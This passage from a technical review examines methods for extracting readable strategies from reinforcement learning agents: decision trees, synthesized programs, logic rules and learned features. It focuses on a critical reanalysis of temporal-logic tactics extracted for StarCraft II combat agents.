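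These experiments measured playing strength, so they do not establish how often a tree and its policy would choose the same move. The trees that Soemers and colleagues inspected by hand are more informative. In tic-tac-toe, a logit tree with one question picked out blocking a line of two, while a best-action tree picked out playing in the centre. Both are sensible, but the content of a very short summary evidently depends on the form of the tree's output. In Hex, the first pattern in the logit trees discouraged moves in the second ring of cells from the edge. Soemers and colleagues know of no tactical reason for this and suspect that it results from weak play during training. The pattern may describe the agent accurately even though it is bad advice for a beginner.

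### Programs for real-time strategy games

In a strategy game, many units need orders at once, and a program can handle them with a loop. *Programmatic Strategies for Real-Time Strategy Games* (Mariño, Moraes and colleagues, 2021) presents LS2, a system that writes short programs for µRTS, a small research game in which players gather resources, train units and fight on a grid. The programs can use loops over units, if-then-else conditions, and ready-made commands such as "harvest", "train" and "attack".

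LS2 first shrinks the language its programs are written in. A search algorithm plays a game against itself, and LS2 keeps a small set of commands that can reproduce every action in that game and drops conditions that were always true or always false. It then starts from a random program and improves it over 400 rounds. In each round, it creates 70 altered copies of the current program and 20 new random programs, and plays each of them against the current program twice. If the best of these beats the current program, LS2 adopts it. One run therefore takes about 72,000 matches.

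Mariño and colleagues entered the results in a tournament on four maps, against search algorithms and against programs that four professional programmers wrote in the same language.

| Player | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| Best programmer | 79.8% |
| Best search algorithm | 68.9% |
| LS2 | 68.6% |
| Second-best programmer | 63.6% |
| LS2 without the shrinking step | 54.7% |

LS2 came first on two maps, but on a third it won only 39% of its matches, while the best programmer's program won 99%.

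One of the LS2 programs has only seven lines. A unit attacks if an enemy is within five cells and harvests otherwise. The program then trains workers and orders the unit to harvest again. This second harvest order gets units moving when a blocked path has left them idle. When Mariño and colleagues removed it, the win rate against one programmer's program fell from 50% to 0%. The order looks redundant in the code because the earlier lines already give every unit something to do, so someone could understand every line and still not know why the program wins.

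LS2 takes only its vocabulary from the search algorithm's game and then looks for programs that win, so its programs don't describe an existing agent. The results make it more plausible that a good strategy can have a short description, but a particular network may still play quite differently.

Later work uses language models and related networks to write such programs. *InnateCoder* (2025) gives a language model the grammar of a µRTS language and prompts it for a strong strategy. *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (2026) is closer to describing an existing strategy, because its task is to approximate a given policy with a program. It treats writing the program as a reinforcement learning problem. On grid-based tasks, its programs were competitive with those of a leading method, and it needed far less training data.

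### Rules with variables

The rules so far name everything separately. "Attack the defenders of the Barracks" and "attack the defenders of the Factory" are two rules, and a new kind of building would require a third. First-order logic avoids this with variables. The rule

attack(D) ← objective(O), defends(D, O), weaker(D)

means that if some defender D of some objective O is weaker than the agent's force, the agent attacks D. It covers any number of objectives. One way to obtain such rules is to learn them for named objects first and then replace the names with variables, as *Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) does.

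Garrido-Merchán extracts first-order rules from a trained network. A program records the network's top-ranked action in every reachable state or, in larger environments, collects states as DAgger does. It then builds an ordered list of rules one at a time. Each rule has up to three added conditions, and the program gives priority to rules that cover many of the remaining states and are usually right about them. The finished list runs as a program in the logic language Prolog.

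In one test, an agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Nine rules learned on an 8-by-8 grid earned average returns of 0.947 on a 6-by-6 grid and 0.988 on a 16-by-16 grid, neither of which was used to extract the rules. Decision trees that used cell coordinates worked on the original grid but scored zero on the others.

This is an impressive result for nine rules, but much of it depends on one condition, which searches for the shortest path to an object and returns the next move. A rule such as "move along the shortest path to the goal" is easy to read because the condition hides the path-finding, and nothing suggests that the network uses the same search. The advantage disappears in tasks that have no objects to relate. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole using four numerical inputs, the rules earned less reward than ordinary decision trees in all 15 runs.

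### Rules learned during training

Some researchers avoid the gap between a network and its substitute by making the readable policy part of training. *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this for Atari games. A vision network estimates the coordinates of the objects on the screen. A neural policy plays the game and learns from the reward, while a second policy, made of equations over the coordinates, learns to give the same action probabilities. A penalty on the second policy's weights keeps the equations short. After training, the equations choose the actions without the neural policy.

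The table compares their scores with those of an ordinary neural agent and NUDGE, which learns weighted first-order rules with guidance from a network.

| Game | Equations | Neural agent | NUDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.9 | 20.4 | −7.2 |
| Breakout | 409.6 | 259.6 | 3.4 |
| Enduro | 843.7 | 676.9 | 2.4 |
| Freeway | 32.7 | 28.7 | 21.4 |
| Seaquest | 2,665.7 | 1,804.8 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,232.6 | 1,184.6 | 80 |

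The equations roughly match the neural agent, and some of the differences are small compared with the variation across three training runs. The comparison with NUDGE is less fair because, for all of these games except Freeway, Luo and colleagues had to adapt a rule template designed for another game. *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* (2023), which introduced NUDGE, warns that the method depends on a sufficiently expressive set of conditions.

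Luo and colleagues' equations are not if-then rules and cannot express logical operations, but they revealed that the Pong agent, like the Pong network with sparse connections, relied on its opponent. One of its decisions depended more on the opponent's paddle than on the ball. Because the equations are the policy, this finding describes the player itself rather than an imitation of it.

First-order rules have also improved since NUDGE, but partly because they no longer have to describe the whole policy. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler et al., 2026) trains agents that combine rules such as "move right if left of a ladder" with a neural policy, and the agents learn what "left of" means in each game. In simplified versions of three Atari games, they matched or beat agents with hand-written definitions. But the neural policy also influences the actions, so the rules alone don't determine what the agent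 will do.

### Order, purpose and size

Rules specify what the agent does in its current situation, but not the order of events or the purpose of its actions. Suppose a decision tree has the agent attack the Starport when it has no aircraft and the Command Center when it has some. Together these rules produce a two-stage plan, but to recognize it, a reader has to know that capturing the Starport provides aircraft, which is a fact about the game that the tree doesn't contain. The tree also doesn't show whether the agent attacks the Starport to get aircraft or gets them only as a by-product.

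If distilled rules can play the game in place of the policy, researchers can use them to generate as many traces as they want and test temporal formulas on those traces. Sometimes they can also prove that a formula holds. Bastani and colleagues tried to prove that a 31-node tree for a simplified Pong never misses the ball. The tree had played perfectly in 50 games, but a solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillates and may miss. The researchers located the bad move in the tree, added one node to correct it, and proved in under five seconds that the new tree never loses.

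This is a good argument for using trees as players, but a weaker one for using them as descriptions, because the original network did not have that flaw. Anyone who had read the tree to learn about the network would have wrongly concluded that it did.

The other common objection to trees is their size. Adding more tests can make a tree more faithful to the policy, but the tree soon becomes too large to understand. The trees in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* have about 1,800 internal nodes per agent at depth 15 and about 4,200 at depth 20. For a simulated running robot, Bastani and colleagues' tree had 9,757 nodes and still earned slightly less reward than the network.

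Garrido-Merchán shows why this happens with numerical features. If the network's choice depends on a weighted sum of all the features, the boundary between two actions runs diagonally, and rules with thresholds on single features can only approximate it in steps. With d features, halving the disagreement between the rules and the network multiplies the number of cells along the boundary by about 2^(d−1), which is 8 for four features and 128 for eight. True-or-false features such as AirPresent avoid this problem, but they discard exact positions, so a tree that uses only these features could not reliably reproduce the grid cell to which the StarCraft II network sends its units.

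A reader can understand a single decision without reading the whole tree, since it takes at most 15 questions in a tree of depth 15, but this doesn't give an overview of the strategy. Another option is to prune the tree. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) starts from a large distilled tree and removes branches step by step, using the number of leaves as a rough measure of readability, so a reader can follow how the small tree came from the large one. Pruning works well when a few questions determine most of the important choices. Bastani and colleagues needed only three nodes for a tree that balances a pole while moving to the right. But *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that some networks are hard to approximate with a tree, and the trees then play badly.

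A short, successful set of rules may still work differently from the agent. The final stage of Garrido-Merchán's method edits the rules whenever this increases their return. On the key-and-door task, the edited rules outperformed networks with limited training in all 15 runs. They improved by departing from the network's behavior, so each such improvement makes them a less accurate description of the network.

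Measuring fidelity as well as strength would reveal such departures. Training the rules into the agent, as Luo and colleagues do with equations, eliminates the departures. But this produces a new agent that people can inspect and doesn't explain an existing one.

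## How high-level features are chosen and what they leave out

A formula can describe a strategy only in terms of the chosen features. If no feature records how much health the agent's units have left, no search will find a description that refers to health, even if the agent's choices depend heavily on it. The same limit applies to rules whose conditions are features. Someone therefore has to choose what the traces record before searching for a description.

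Researchers disagree about whether features should be written by people or learned by a program. People who know the game can give each feature a definition that anyone can check, but the description is then limited to what they expected to matter. Learning features from data may reveal something nobody expected, but the learned features may have misleading names or no names at all. The case for written definitions is stronger when the game engine supplies exact data, as in StarCraft II, though choosing which features to include is a harder problem.

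### The StarCraft II feature extractor

Sequeira and colleagues wrote a program that turns the engine's data into features. It computes them for unit groups, which are named sets of unit types:

| Group | Members |
|---|---|
| Blue | All Friendly units |
| Red | All Enemy combat units and the Command Center |
| Air | Banshees |
| Ground | All combat units on the ground and the Command Center |
| Mobile | Ground units that can move |
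| ProductionFacility | Barracks, Engineering Bay, Factory, Starport |
| Obstacle | Supply depots, buildings that serve as barriers |

Each unit type also has a group of its own, so a formula can be as general as "advances on a production facility" or as specific as "advances on the Starport". The features fall into nine kinds:

| Feature | Definition |
|---|---|
| Presence | At least one unit of the group is alive. |
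| Defenders | A building and a unit of the defending group are both present. |
| Distance | The smallest distance between any two units of the two groups, as a share of the greatest distance on the board. Up to 0.05 is "melee", up to 0.1 is "close", and anything more is "far". |
| Relative cost | The Friendly group's total resource cost divided by the Enemy group's, sorted into "advantage", "balanced" and "disadvantage". |
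| Under attack | The group's total health is lower than at the previous step. |
| Advancing | The group's centre of mass moves within 1.15 radians (66 degrees) of the direction of the other group's centre. |
| Retreating | The group's centre of mass moves away from the other group's centre. |
| Between | For at least 25% of the pairs of one Friendly and one Enemy unit, a barrier unit lies on the line between them, give or take 0.1 radians. |
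| Action | Some unit in the group carries out a given kind of order. |

Distance and relative cost can also be "undefined" if units are missing. The paper gives the same cut-off, a ratio below 0.9, for both "advantage" and "disadvantage". This is evidently a misprint, so readers need the published code to find the real values. Sequeira and colleagues set the thresholds by trial, keeping those that produced features that seemed to describe the game accurately.

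The feature names suggest more than the program measures. "Under attack" can be false during a battle if reinforcements arrive and raise the group's total health. "Advancing" covers 37% of possible directions, so a group that wanders at random in the open will often count as advancing on something. A group can also count as advancing when units at the back die and the rest stand still, because its centre of mass moves forward.

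The program must use a narrower test for the defender features than the printed definition, which requires only that a defending unit exist somewhere in the game. The Command Center itself belongs to Red, so under that definition "Red defends the Command Center" would be true at the start of every game. The feature was true at some point in only 49% of the random agent's games, which is about how often siege tanks guard the building.

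Action features leave out the destination of an order. An attack move by the Banshees counts the same whether they fly towards the Command Center or away from it, although the advancing features partly make up for this. The reported totals for each kind of order look too high. For the random agent, each of the four kinds occurs in 67% to 69% of steps. An agent that chose one of the four kinds at random for each of four unit types would produce any given kind in 1 − 0.75^4, or 68%, of steps. The totals therefore seem to include orders to unit types that the agent doesn't have. It is unclear whether the features in the formulas count these orders too.

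### Picking the 51 features

The extractor can produce far more features than the 51 in the study. Sequeira and colleagues chose the unit groups using their knowledge of the game and the rules of their hand-written expert, and aimed for the smallest number that would allow a meaningful description. The result matches the expert's rules closely:

| Part of the expert's rules | Matching feature |
|---|---|
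| The way to the Command Center is open | No obstacle between Blue and the Command Center |
| The Command Center is undefended | Red does not defend the Command Center |
| There are Banshees | Friendly Air is present |
| Attack with the Banshees alone | Air targets the Command Center |
| There is a Starport | The Enemy Starport is present |
| The force is stronger than the defenders | Relative cost of Blue and Red (approximate) |
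| Do nothing | Blue has no orders |

Of the features, strength matches the expert's conditions least closely. The expert counts the units on each side, weights them by how well each type fights the other, and considers only the defenders of one objective. The feature instead compares the total cost of each side's whole army, so a tactic that includes an "advantage" can only approximate the expert's condition.

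The choice of features partly explains why the method recovers the expert's rules. The search still had to pick the right combinations out of more than 100,000 candidates, so the recovery is evidence that the search and the score work, but it is much weaker evidence that the features would suffice for an agent whose rules nobody knows.

Banshees are the only reinforcements with their own presence feature, so a formula can describe capturing the Starport and attacking with aircraft, but not capturing the Factory and attacking with the new siege tanks. The Barracks also has no feature of its own. If the agent destroys it while another production facility still stands, none of the presence features for buildings changes. The expert's rules never mention tanks or the Barracks, so these gaps matter little for describing the expert, but a trained agent might well treat tanks and the Barracks differently.

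In the replays, Sequeira and colleagues noticed that the trained agent often pulled its ground units away from the enemy as soon as it had captured the Starport. No formula could express this tactic, because the list has no retreating feature for Ground, only one for Blue as a whole, which by then includes the Banshees.

The feature list could have been twice as long without making the computation unmanageable. Doubling the number of both situation and action features would have raised the number of basic condition-action candidates from 78,000 to 312,000. A longer list produces more formulas that score well by chance, but testing them on new games reveals this problem, while a missing feature may never be noticed.

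### A missing feature: remaining health

Unit health is a likely candidate for a decisive variable missing from the features. The trained network receives the health of every unit as input, but the 51 features use health only to detect attacks on the agent's ground units.

Suppose an invented agent attacks the siege tanks as long as its infantry has at least half of its original health, and otherwise withdraws. One of its games might look like this:

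| Time step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health (not in the trace) | 100% | 90% | 75% | 60% | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| UnderAttack | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retreating | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The condition-action template now yields

F(UnderAttack AND X(G[0,2](Retreating))),

which is true because of step 5. In words, the agent comes under attack and then retreats for three steps. If 80% of the agent's games satisfy this formula and 5% of the random agent's do, its score is about 1.9, a little higher than the score for destroying the Command Center in the expert's group with a 72% success rate. A reader would conclude that the agent retreats when attacked.

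That conclusion is wrong in both directions. An unwounded force under light fire keeps fighting, as the agent does at steps 2 to 4, but F ignores those steps. A force that starts a battle already wounded withdraws before anyone shoots at it. More games of the same kind would seem to support the wrong formula rather than correct it, because health runs low in those games only after an attack.

In the trace, the agent acts differently at steps 4 and 5 even though the feature values are identical. If the policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state, this proves that the features leave out something relevant to its choice. If the policy is stochastic, the difference could be chance, and a researcher would need many repetitions to tell. A practical way to check for missing information is to fit a decision tree to the same features, since no tree can match the network's choices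 when they differ between states with the same feature values. If even a large tree matches the network poorly, that would be a reason to add features before searching for formulas.

### What people look for in StarCraft agents

Another way to find missing features is to ask what people pay attention to when they watch the game. Pocius, Neal and Fern (2019, *Strategic Tasks for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*) did this when designing three small StarCraft II tasks. They argue that Atari games and similar tasks are poorly suited to research on explanation, because single decisions rarely affect the outcome and many of the games lack built-in high-level abstractions.

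To address this, they put the abstraction into the actions. In one task, five Marauders repeatedly choose which of four enemy groups to fight. In another, the agent invests in troops, in buildings that produce troops, or in its economy. In the third, it can also scout the opponent's base or block the opponent's scouting. A player can understand each of these actions without a feature extractor. The tasks preserve building, fighting, moving and scouting, the four categories of decision that people look for, according to an earlier study.

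In that earlier study, Penney, Dodge and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents*, showed ten pairs of players a 16-minute replay and told them that an AI controlled one side. Both sides were really professional players. The pairs marked 228 decision points that they considered critical, some of which fell into more than one category:

| Category | Decision points |
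|---|---|
| Building and producing | 114 |
| Fighting | 98 |
| Moving | 26 |
| Scouting | 23 |

Sequeira and colleagues' features cover fighting and moving, which is reasonable for their task because the agent produces nothing and sees the whole map. In a full game of StarCraft II, similar features would miss half of what these players marked.

Players can suggest useful features, but they are a poor guide to which ones are safe to drop, because they can overlook events they consider critical. Eight of the ten pairs marked the building of new bases as critical, but seven pairs overlooked at least one new base. In eight of the nine cases where something distracted them, the distraction was fighting or the prospect of it. They also stopped marking scouting decisions once the fighting started, although scouting continued.

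Of the 202 questions that the pairs asked aloud, 148 were about what was happening or had happened in the game, and only 21 were about why a player did or didn't do something. Two pairs asked 140 of the 202, so the exact proportions mean little. But professional commentators show a similar pattern. In *How the Experts Do It* (2017), 595 of their 1,024 explanations covered what was happening, and only 33 covered why.

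The same study recorded where the commentators looked. They nearly always kept the list of units and buildings in production on screen, and they opened the list of existing units by type 51 times, usually because a fight was about to start. They also switched to a single player's view 36 times, 29 of them to judge what that player had learned by scouting. Their use of the lists supports grouping features by unit type. The switches in view suggest that a full game would also need features for what each side knows about the other, which the combat task didn't need.

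### Classifiers and learned concepts

Some environments provide only images, so a program has to recognise the features in them. The simplest approach is to train a classifier on many states labelled by people. Sequeira and colleagues considered this but found it unnecessary for most features because they had the game engine's data. However, they began developing classifiers for activities that are hard to define by hand, such as which group is firing at which.

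Temporal formulas are sensitive to a classifier's mistakes. Suppose a classifier wrongly reports an event in 1% of steps, independently of one another. Then 87% of 200-step games will contain at least one false alarm, which is enough to make F(event) true. The formula would not gain an advantage in a comparison with random play, because the random agent's games contain the same false alarms. But the false alarms would also hide any real difference in how often the event occurs.

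Labelling by hand is also expensive. *CDE* (2025) describes another system that gets its labels from a vision-language model instead of people. Because such labels may be wrong, CDE's own method uses a model's output only as noisy guidance while the policy learns.

A concept bottleneck model goes further and builds the features into the network. One part of the network estimates named concepts, and another makes the decision from those estimates alone. The estimates can still carry other information, so the named concepts do not necessarily explain the decision. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures this "concept leakage" by how far a model's accuracy exceeds the best accuracy achievable from the true concept values. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) considers leakage the most fundamental drawback of learning concepts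 from labels. In a game, a learned "Starport defended" concept might also carry information about health, and a formula that contains it would then not mean what it appears to mean.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) applies two tests for leakage to image classifiers. If a model has no leakage, shuffling the concepts should reduce its accuracy to chance, and replacing its own concept values with the true ones should not reduce its accuracy. Using the true values improved three of the models but sharply lowered the accuracy of a fourth, which had evidently relied on something besides the concepts' meanings.

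*Prism* (2026) describes a Go-playing agent whose network learned its own concepts, which have numbers instead of names. Concept C16 applied in 15.4% of positions. When the researchers replaced the agent's moves in those positions with random ones, its win rate against the program GnuGo fell from 100% to 51.8%, while most other concepts made a difference of less than five percentage points. This shows that learning can find distinctions that matter, but "when C16 applies" is useless in a formula until someone works out what C16 is.

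### Learning concepts from temporal rules

*Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, 2026) uses temporal logic to tie each concept's name to its intended meaning. Its network takes images of a grid and has to recognise concepts such as "agent", "wall" and "lava" in each cell, without any labels for cells. In the hardest version of one game, it receives only three labels per recorded run: whether the agent reached the goal, whether it stepped on lava, and whether a door opened. The rest of the training signal comes from hand-written rules such as "if the agent moves right and stays in the same cell, the next cell is a wall", with an exception for the closed door.

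The F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false detections, was 0.98 with 50 runs and reached the maximum of 1.00 with 200 or more. An earlier method using the same rules and labels reached 0.78, even with 3,200 runs.

The result depends on two training techniques. A network can satisfy the rule about walls by never detecting the agent anywhere, just as an agent that never gets aircraft satisfies every rule about what it does with them. Andreoni and colleagues therefore prevent training on a rule from changing the concepts in its "if" part. Without this safeguard, the score fell to 0.25. The second technique stops the network from becoming certain too early, and without it the score fell to 0.63. Both failed versions still had outputs named "agent" and "lava", so the names alone do not show what the outputs detect.

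The method also needs complete rules for how the environment changes, no randomness, and concepts that are visible in a single image. Andreoni and colleagues warn that with weaker rules, a network may satisfy all of them using concepts with unintended meanings. Nobody could write complete rules for StarCraft II, where only the engine determines how a battle goes. The method solves the problem of recognising features, but people still choose which ones to include.

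### Searching for features in numerical data

A program can also build the true-or-false features from recorded numbers. *Mining Beyond the Bools* (Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues, 2026) starts from traces of whole numbers, such as the coordinates of a player, a goal and several holes. The program first searches for functions that explain how each number changes from one step to the next, such as "add 1". It then checks which variables are equal and which are smaller than others. Each function and comparison becomes a feature for an ordinary formula search.

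In a Frozen Lake example, the program learned two formulas from two successful and two failed games. One was the correct goal, "eventually the player is at the goal". The other was a false safety rule, "the player never moves up", which happened to separate the successful games from the failed ones. A controller built from the two formulas fell into a hole. Given this failure as a new negative example, the program learned to avoid two of the three holes, and after another fall it learned to avoid all three.

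The comparisons make the formulas general. After at most 12 successful and 12 failed games, the controllers won on all 50 test boards, which had different layouts. The best imitation methods won on 42 of them after 1,000 successful games. When Kouteili and colleagues encoded each number as separate bits instead, the search returned formulas such as "eventually bit 1 of x is on", which are not usable as explanations.

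The formula can leave out a recorded variable that matters if it doesn't vary in the training games. In a second game, the player has to walk around a cliff, and the traces include the cliff's height. When all the training games took place on one board, with a cliff one row high, the formula left out the height. The controller won on only 17 of 50 boards with other dimensions. After training on varied boards, it won on all 50. A StarCraft II feature that barely varies in the recorded games could be left out of the description for the same reason.

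This approach would only partly help with the health example. It compares variables with one another, so it could express "health is below half" only if the traces also included half of the original health as a variable. The number of comparisons also grows quickly. For example, 100 units with one health value each form 4,950 pairs. Finally, Kouteili and colleagues set out to recover the objective of a game, which good play on any board has to respect, and an individual agent's habits may be harder to find.

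### Features proposed by language models

Language models can write feature definitions as code, which combines some advantages of hand-written and learned features. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations* (2026), a model writes short functions for a grid game, such as key_ahead, which returns 1 if the cell in front of the agent contains a key. It then writes a policy that uses these features. People watch the policy play, and if it fails, they describe the failure and prompt the model again.

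Anyone can read key_ahead and test it on a few positions, which is impossible with C16. But watching the policy is a weak test of its features, because a policy can succeed even if one of them is wrong in situations that rarely matter. To describe an existing agent, a researcher could have a language model propose a long list of features without showing it any known policy, then test each definition against the game's data. This would at least avoid fitting the list to rules the researcher already expects to find.

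People seem to find such proposals useful. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied language-model agents that play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and conquest. Three developers of the training environment rated 54 proposed features without knowing where each came from. Some came from a language model that summarised the games, and others from sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into many separate features. The developers rated the summaries highly, probably because they captured strategies that unfold over many moves. Single autoencoder features did much worse than groups of related ones. These ratings are encouraging, but they come from only three people, all of whom knew the environment well, and a feature that developers find clear and useful can still be wrong about a particular game.

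## How well the extracted strategies match what the agents do

A formula built from clear features can still describe an agent badly. Researchers can check for this by trying the method on an agent whose strategy they already know, or by testing the formulas on new games. Sequeira and colleagues tried the method on their hand-written expert. They also set games aside for testing the formulas, but reported no results from them.

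### Three agents, 1,000 games each

Sequeira and colleagues drew 1,000 random starting positions for the StarCraft II combat task. The expert, the trained agent and the random agent each played 1,000 games.

| | Expert | Trained agent | Random agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which the Command Center fell | 52% | 13% | 4% |
| Games in which the agent lost all its units | 19% | 24% | 63% |
| Games in which time ran out | 29% | 64% | 34% |
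| Games in which both secondary objectives fell | 4% | 5% | 1% |
| Steps spent advancing on the Command Center | 8% | 28% | 14% |
| Steps in which the Command Center lost health | 23% | 5% | 4% |

The trained agent was the best of several networks, most of which needed millions of training steps to start reaching the Command Center consistently. It spends much more time moving towards the Command Center than the expert does, but rarely damages it. It did clearly learn to stay alive. Sequeira and colleagues argue that a weak agent is a harder test for their method because the agent's behaviour is less coherent.

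To interpret the expert's four clusters, the researchers watched replays and drew maps of where the units had been.

| Expert cluster | Games | Behaviour in the replays | Command Center fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 245 | The way is obstructed and there is no Starport. The agent often captures a secondary objective but usually loses all its units. | 40% |
| 1 | 224 | The agent stays put, or captures one objective and then stays put. | about 0% |
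| 2 | 224 | The way is open and the agent goes straight for the Command Center. | 72% |
| 3 | 207 | The agent captures the Starport and attacks with Banshees. | 100% |

The figures for the other clusters already account for the expert's overall success rate of 52%, so the figure for cluster 1 follows from them. These groups make sense to anyone who knows the expert's rules, so the clustering worked well here.

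### The expert's rules and the tactics found

Sequeira and colleagues published 17 tactics for the expert's clusters and found that they matched the six rules well. The match is more mixed when each rule is compared with its closest tactic.

| Expert's rule | Closest tactic | Expert's games in the cluster | Random games | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Centre lane open, Command Center undefended: attack it | Command Center undefended, then ground units target it for 61 steps | 78% | 1% | Mostly recovered |
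| 2. Banshees available: attack the Command Center with them alone | Aircraft present, then aircraft target the Command Center for 61 steps | 100% | 0% | Recovered, except for "alone" |
| 3. Starport with weaker defenders: attack it | None | | | Missed |
| 4. Clear path, Command Center's defenders weaker: attack it | Army at an advantage, then ground units target the Command Center for 51 steps | 2% | 0% | Partly recovered |
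| 5. Another objective with weaker defenders: attack it | None | | | Missed |
| 6. Otherwise do nothing | Command Center defended, then ground units idle for 201 steps | 34% | 0% | Partly recovered |

The tactic for rule 1 leaves out the open lane, although the feature list included obstacles. For rule 6, the method found the waiting and two of the circumstances in which it happens, a defended Command Center and a missing Starport. The full condition is that none of the first five rules applies, but the method could not find this because a template has room for only one feature. No tactic expresses the order of priority among the rules.

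The omission of rule 3 is the most serious, because capturing the Starport is the first half of the expert's most successful plan. In cluster 3, the best tactic for obtaining aircraft has the ground units idle until aircraft are present, and it includes no action that would obtain the Banshees. Sequeira and colleagues interpret this tactic as evidence that the ground units hold back while the aircraft attack. The replays support that interpretation, but the formula covers only the time before the aircraft arrive.

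None of the 17 tactics describes the expert approaching or attacking a secondary objective, even though four of the action features record advances on the Starport or on production facilities in general. One likely reason is that the action-goal template depends on the last step before the goal comes true. When the last defender dies, the infantry is probably standing and shooting rather than advancing.

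The method also allows only three situation features per cluster. Every game in cluster 3 had a defended Starport, compared with 51% of the random agent's games, so this feature would have scored about 0.68. That is just below the 0.70 scored by the third-place feature, being close to the Command Center. The full results, which Sequeira and colleagues released separately, may therefore contain a better tactic for the Starport.

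### Tactics found in only a few games

The tactic listed for rule 4 is true of 2% of the games in its cluster. Since the score depends on the exact rates, it is possible to work backwards from the printed scores to the number of games:

- In 4 of the 245 games, the army had an advantage and its ground units then targeted the Command Center for 51 steps.
- In 6 games, the ground units targeted the siege tanks until the two sides were balanced.
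- In 7 games, the sides were balanced and the ground units then mostly targeted Hellbats, the enemy's reinforcements, for six steps.

Sequeira and colleagues conclude from these three tactics that the balance of forces determines the expert's target. But at least 228 of the 245 games satisfy none of the tactics. The army had an advantage at some point in about 54 games, and the long attack on the Command Center followed in only four of them. The conclusion is partly right, because the expert does compare forces before attacking, but this evidence would not justify it without the list of rules.

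These tactics could be due to luck, but that is not very likely. If both agents satisfied some formula in one game out of 500, the chance that it would hold in at least four of the expert's 245 games and in none of 1,000 random games would be about one in 4,500. The search tries 1,560 combinations of action, duration and share for each condition, which makes a chance match more likely, though many of the combinations are nearly identical. The bigger problem is that the method reports the best-scoring tactic for each feature, however rare it is. Requiring a tactic to hold in, say, a fifth of the cluster's games would have removed all three and kept the more useful one, in which the ground units target the Command Center until it is destroyed. That tactic holds in 39% of the games in cluster 0, compared with 1% of random games.

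### The trained agent's air attack

The trained agent's clusters contain 535, 158, 2 and 205 games. The formulas are most convincing for the cluster of 158, in which the agent captures the Starport and then attacks by air:

| Formula, in words | Trained agent's games in the cluster | Random games |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gives attack-move orders until it has aircraft | 99% | 3% |
| Once it has aircraft, they carry out attack-moves in at least 90% of the next 101 steps | 39% | 0% |
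| Its aircraft carry out attack-moves until the Command Center falls | 54% | under 0.5% |
| The Command Center falls | 70% | 4% |

An attack-move sends units to a place and has them fight any enemies on the way. The expert instead orders its Banshees to target the Command Center, so the formulas also show a difference in style between two agents with the same plan.

This cluster contains only 18% of the trained agent's games but nearly all of its successes, about 111 of 117. These counts come from success rates of 70% in the cluster's 158 games and 13% in all 900 games. The formulas therefore describe well how this agent wins, but not how it plays in most of its games.

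### Wandering in the centre

In the cluster of 535 games, the agent usually tries to capture a secondary objective and then wanders around the centre of the map, apparently avoiding the enemy. Sequeira and colleagues attribute this to "indecisiveness" in the absence of aircraft, reasoning that the search would have found a tactic if the wandering were purposeful.

That inference is weak because the method could hardly have described such a purpose. No feature records whether the agent is in the centre of the map or how far it is from enemy troops, and neither template can express "stay away from the enemy for the rest of the game". The only similar action feature is retreating from the enemy.

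The search did find a tactic with that feature. In 5% of the games, or about 28, the agent retreated until no Hellions (fast enemy vehicles) were left, which never happened in the random agent's games. Sequeira and colleagues dismiss this tactic because 5% is so close to the random agent's 0%. By that standard, they should also have dismissed the expert's tactics with rates of 2% and 3%, which they accepted as evidence of a known rule. The retreat tactic is too rare to explain the wandering, but it weakens the claim that the search found no sign of avoidance.

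Avoiding the enemy could also make sense for this agent. It loses points for each unit destroyed, and it has little chance against a defended Command Center without aircraft. It loses all its units in only a small share of games, which suggests that it learned some caution, and Sequeira and colleagues credit it with a strategy good enough to avoid frequent defeat. The network's action probabilities could help show whether the agent is avoiding the enemy or is undecided. They should consistently favor places away from enemy troops if it is avoiding the enemy, and be spread fairly evenly over many destinations if it is undecided.

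The other tactics for this cluster are also less informative than they look. In one, the agent comes close to a production facility and then gives attack-move orders in at least 70% of the next 201 steps. This holds in 69% of the cluster's games and 9% of the random agent's games, but the difference may have nothing to do with the facility. The trained agent gives attack-move orders in 79% of all its steps and the random agent in 67%, so the 70% threshold falls between their overall rates. The trained agent's games also last longer, which leaves more room for a 201-step window.

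In another tactic, the agent attacks the Command Center when no Hellions are present. Sequeira and colleagues take this to mean that the agent first defeats the Hellions guarding a secondary objective, but about a third of the maps have no Hellions to begin with, because each game uses only two of three types of defender. The "attack" is also only one step in which ground units target the Command Center.

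### Two clusters with swapped labels

The labels on the results for the trained agent's last two clusters are swapped. Cluster 2 contains only two games, so its satisfaction rates can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, but the tactics listed for it have rates such as 96%, 93% and 85%. Every rate listed for cluster 3, which contains 205 games, is 50% or 100%.

Three other details confirm the swap:

- The tactics with a rate of 50% have a score of 10.82, which requires exactly half of the games. Half of 205 is not a whole number, and the nearest possible scores would be 10.76 and 10.88.
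- In every game behind the results listed for cluster 3, all production facilities disappear, so both secondary objectives must have fallen. The trained agent achieved this in only 5% of its games, but 205 games would be 23%.
- In every game behind the results listed for cluster 2, the agent loses all its units. The replays show such defeats in the cluster of 205 games, and that number fits the agent's overall defeat rate of 24%.

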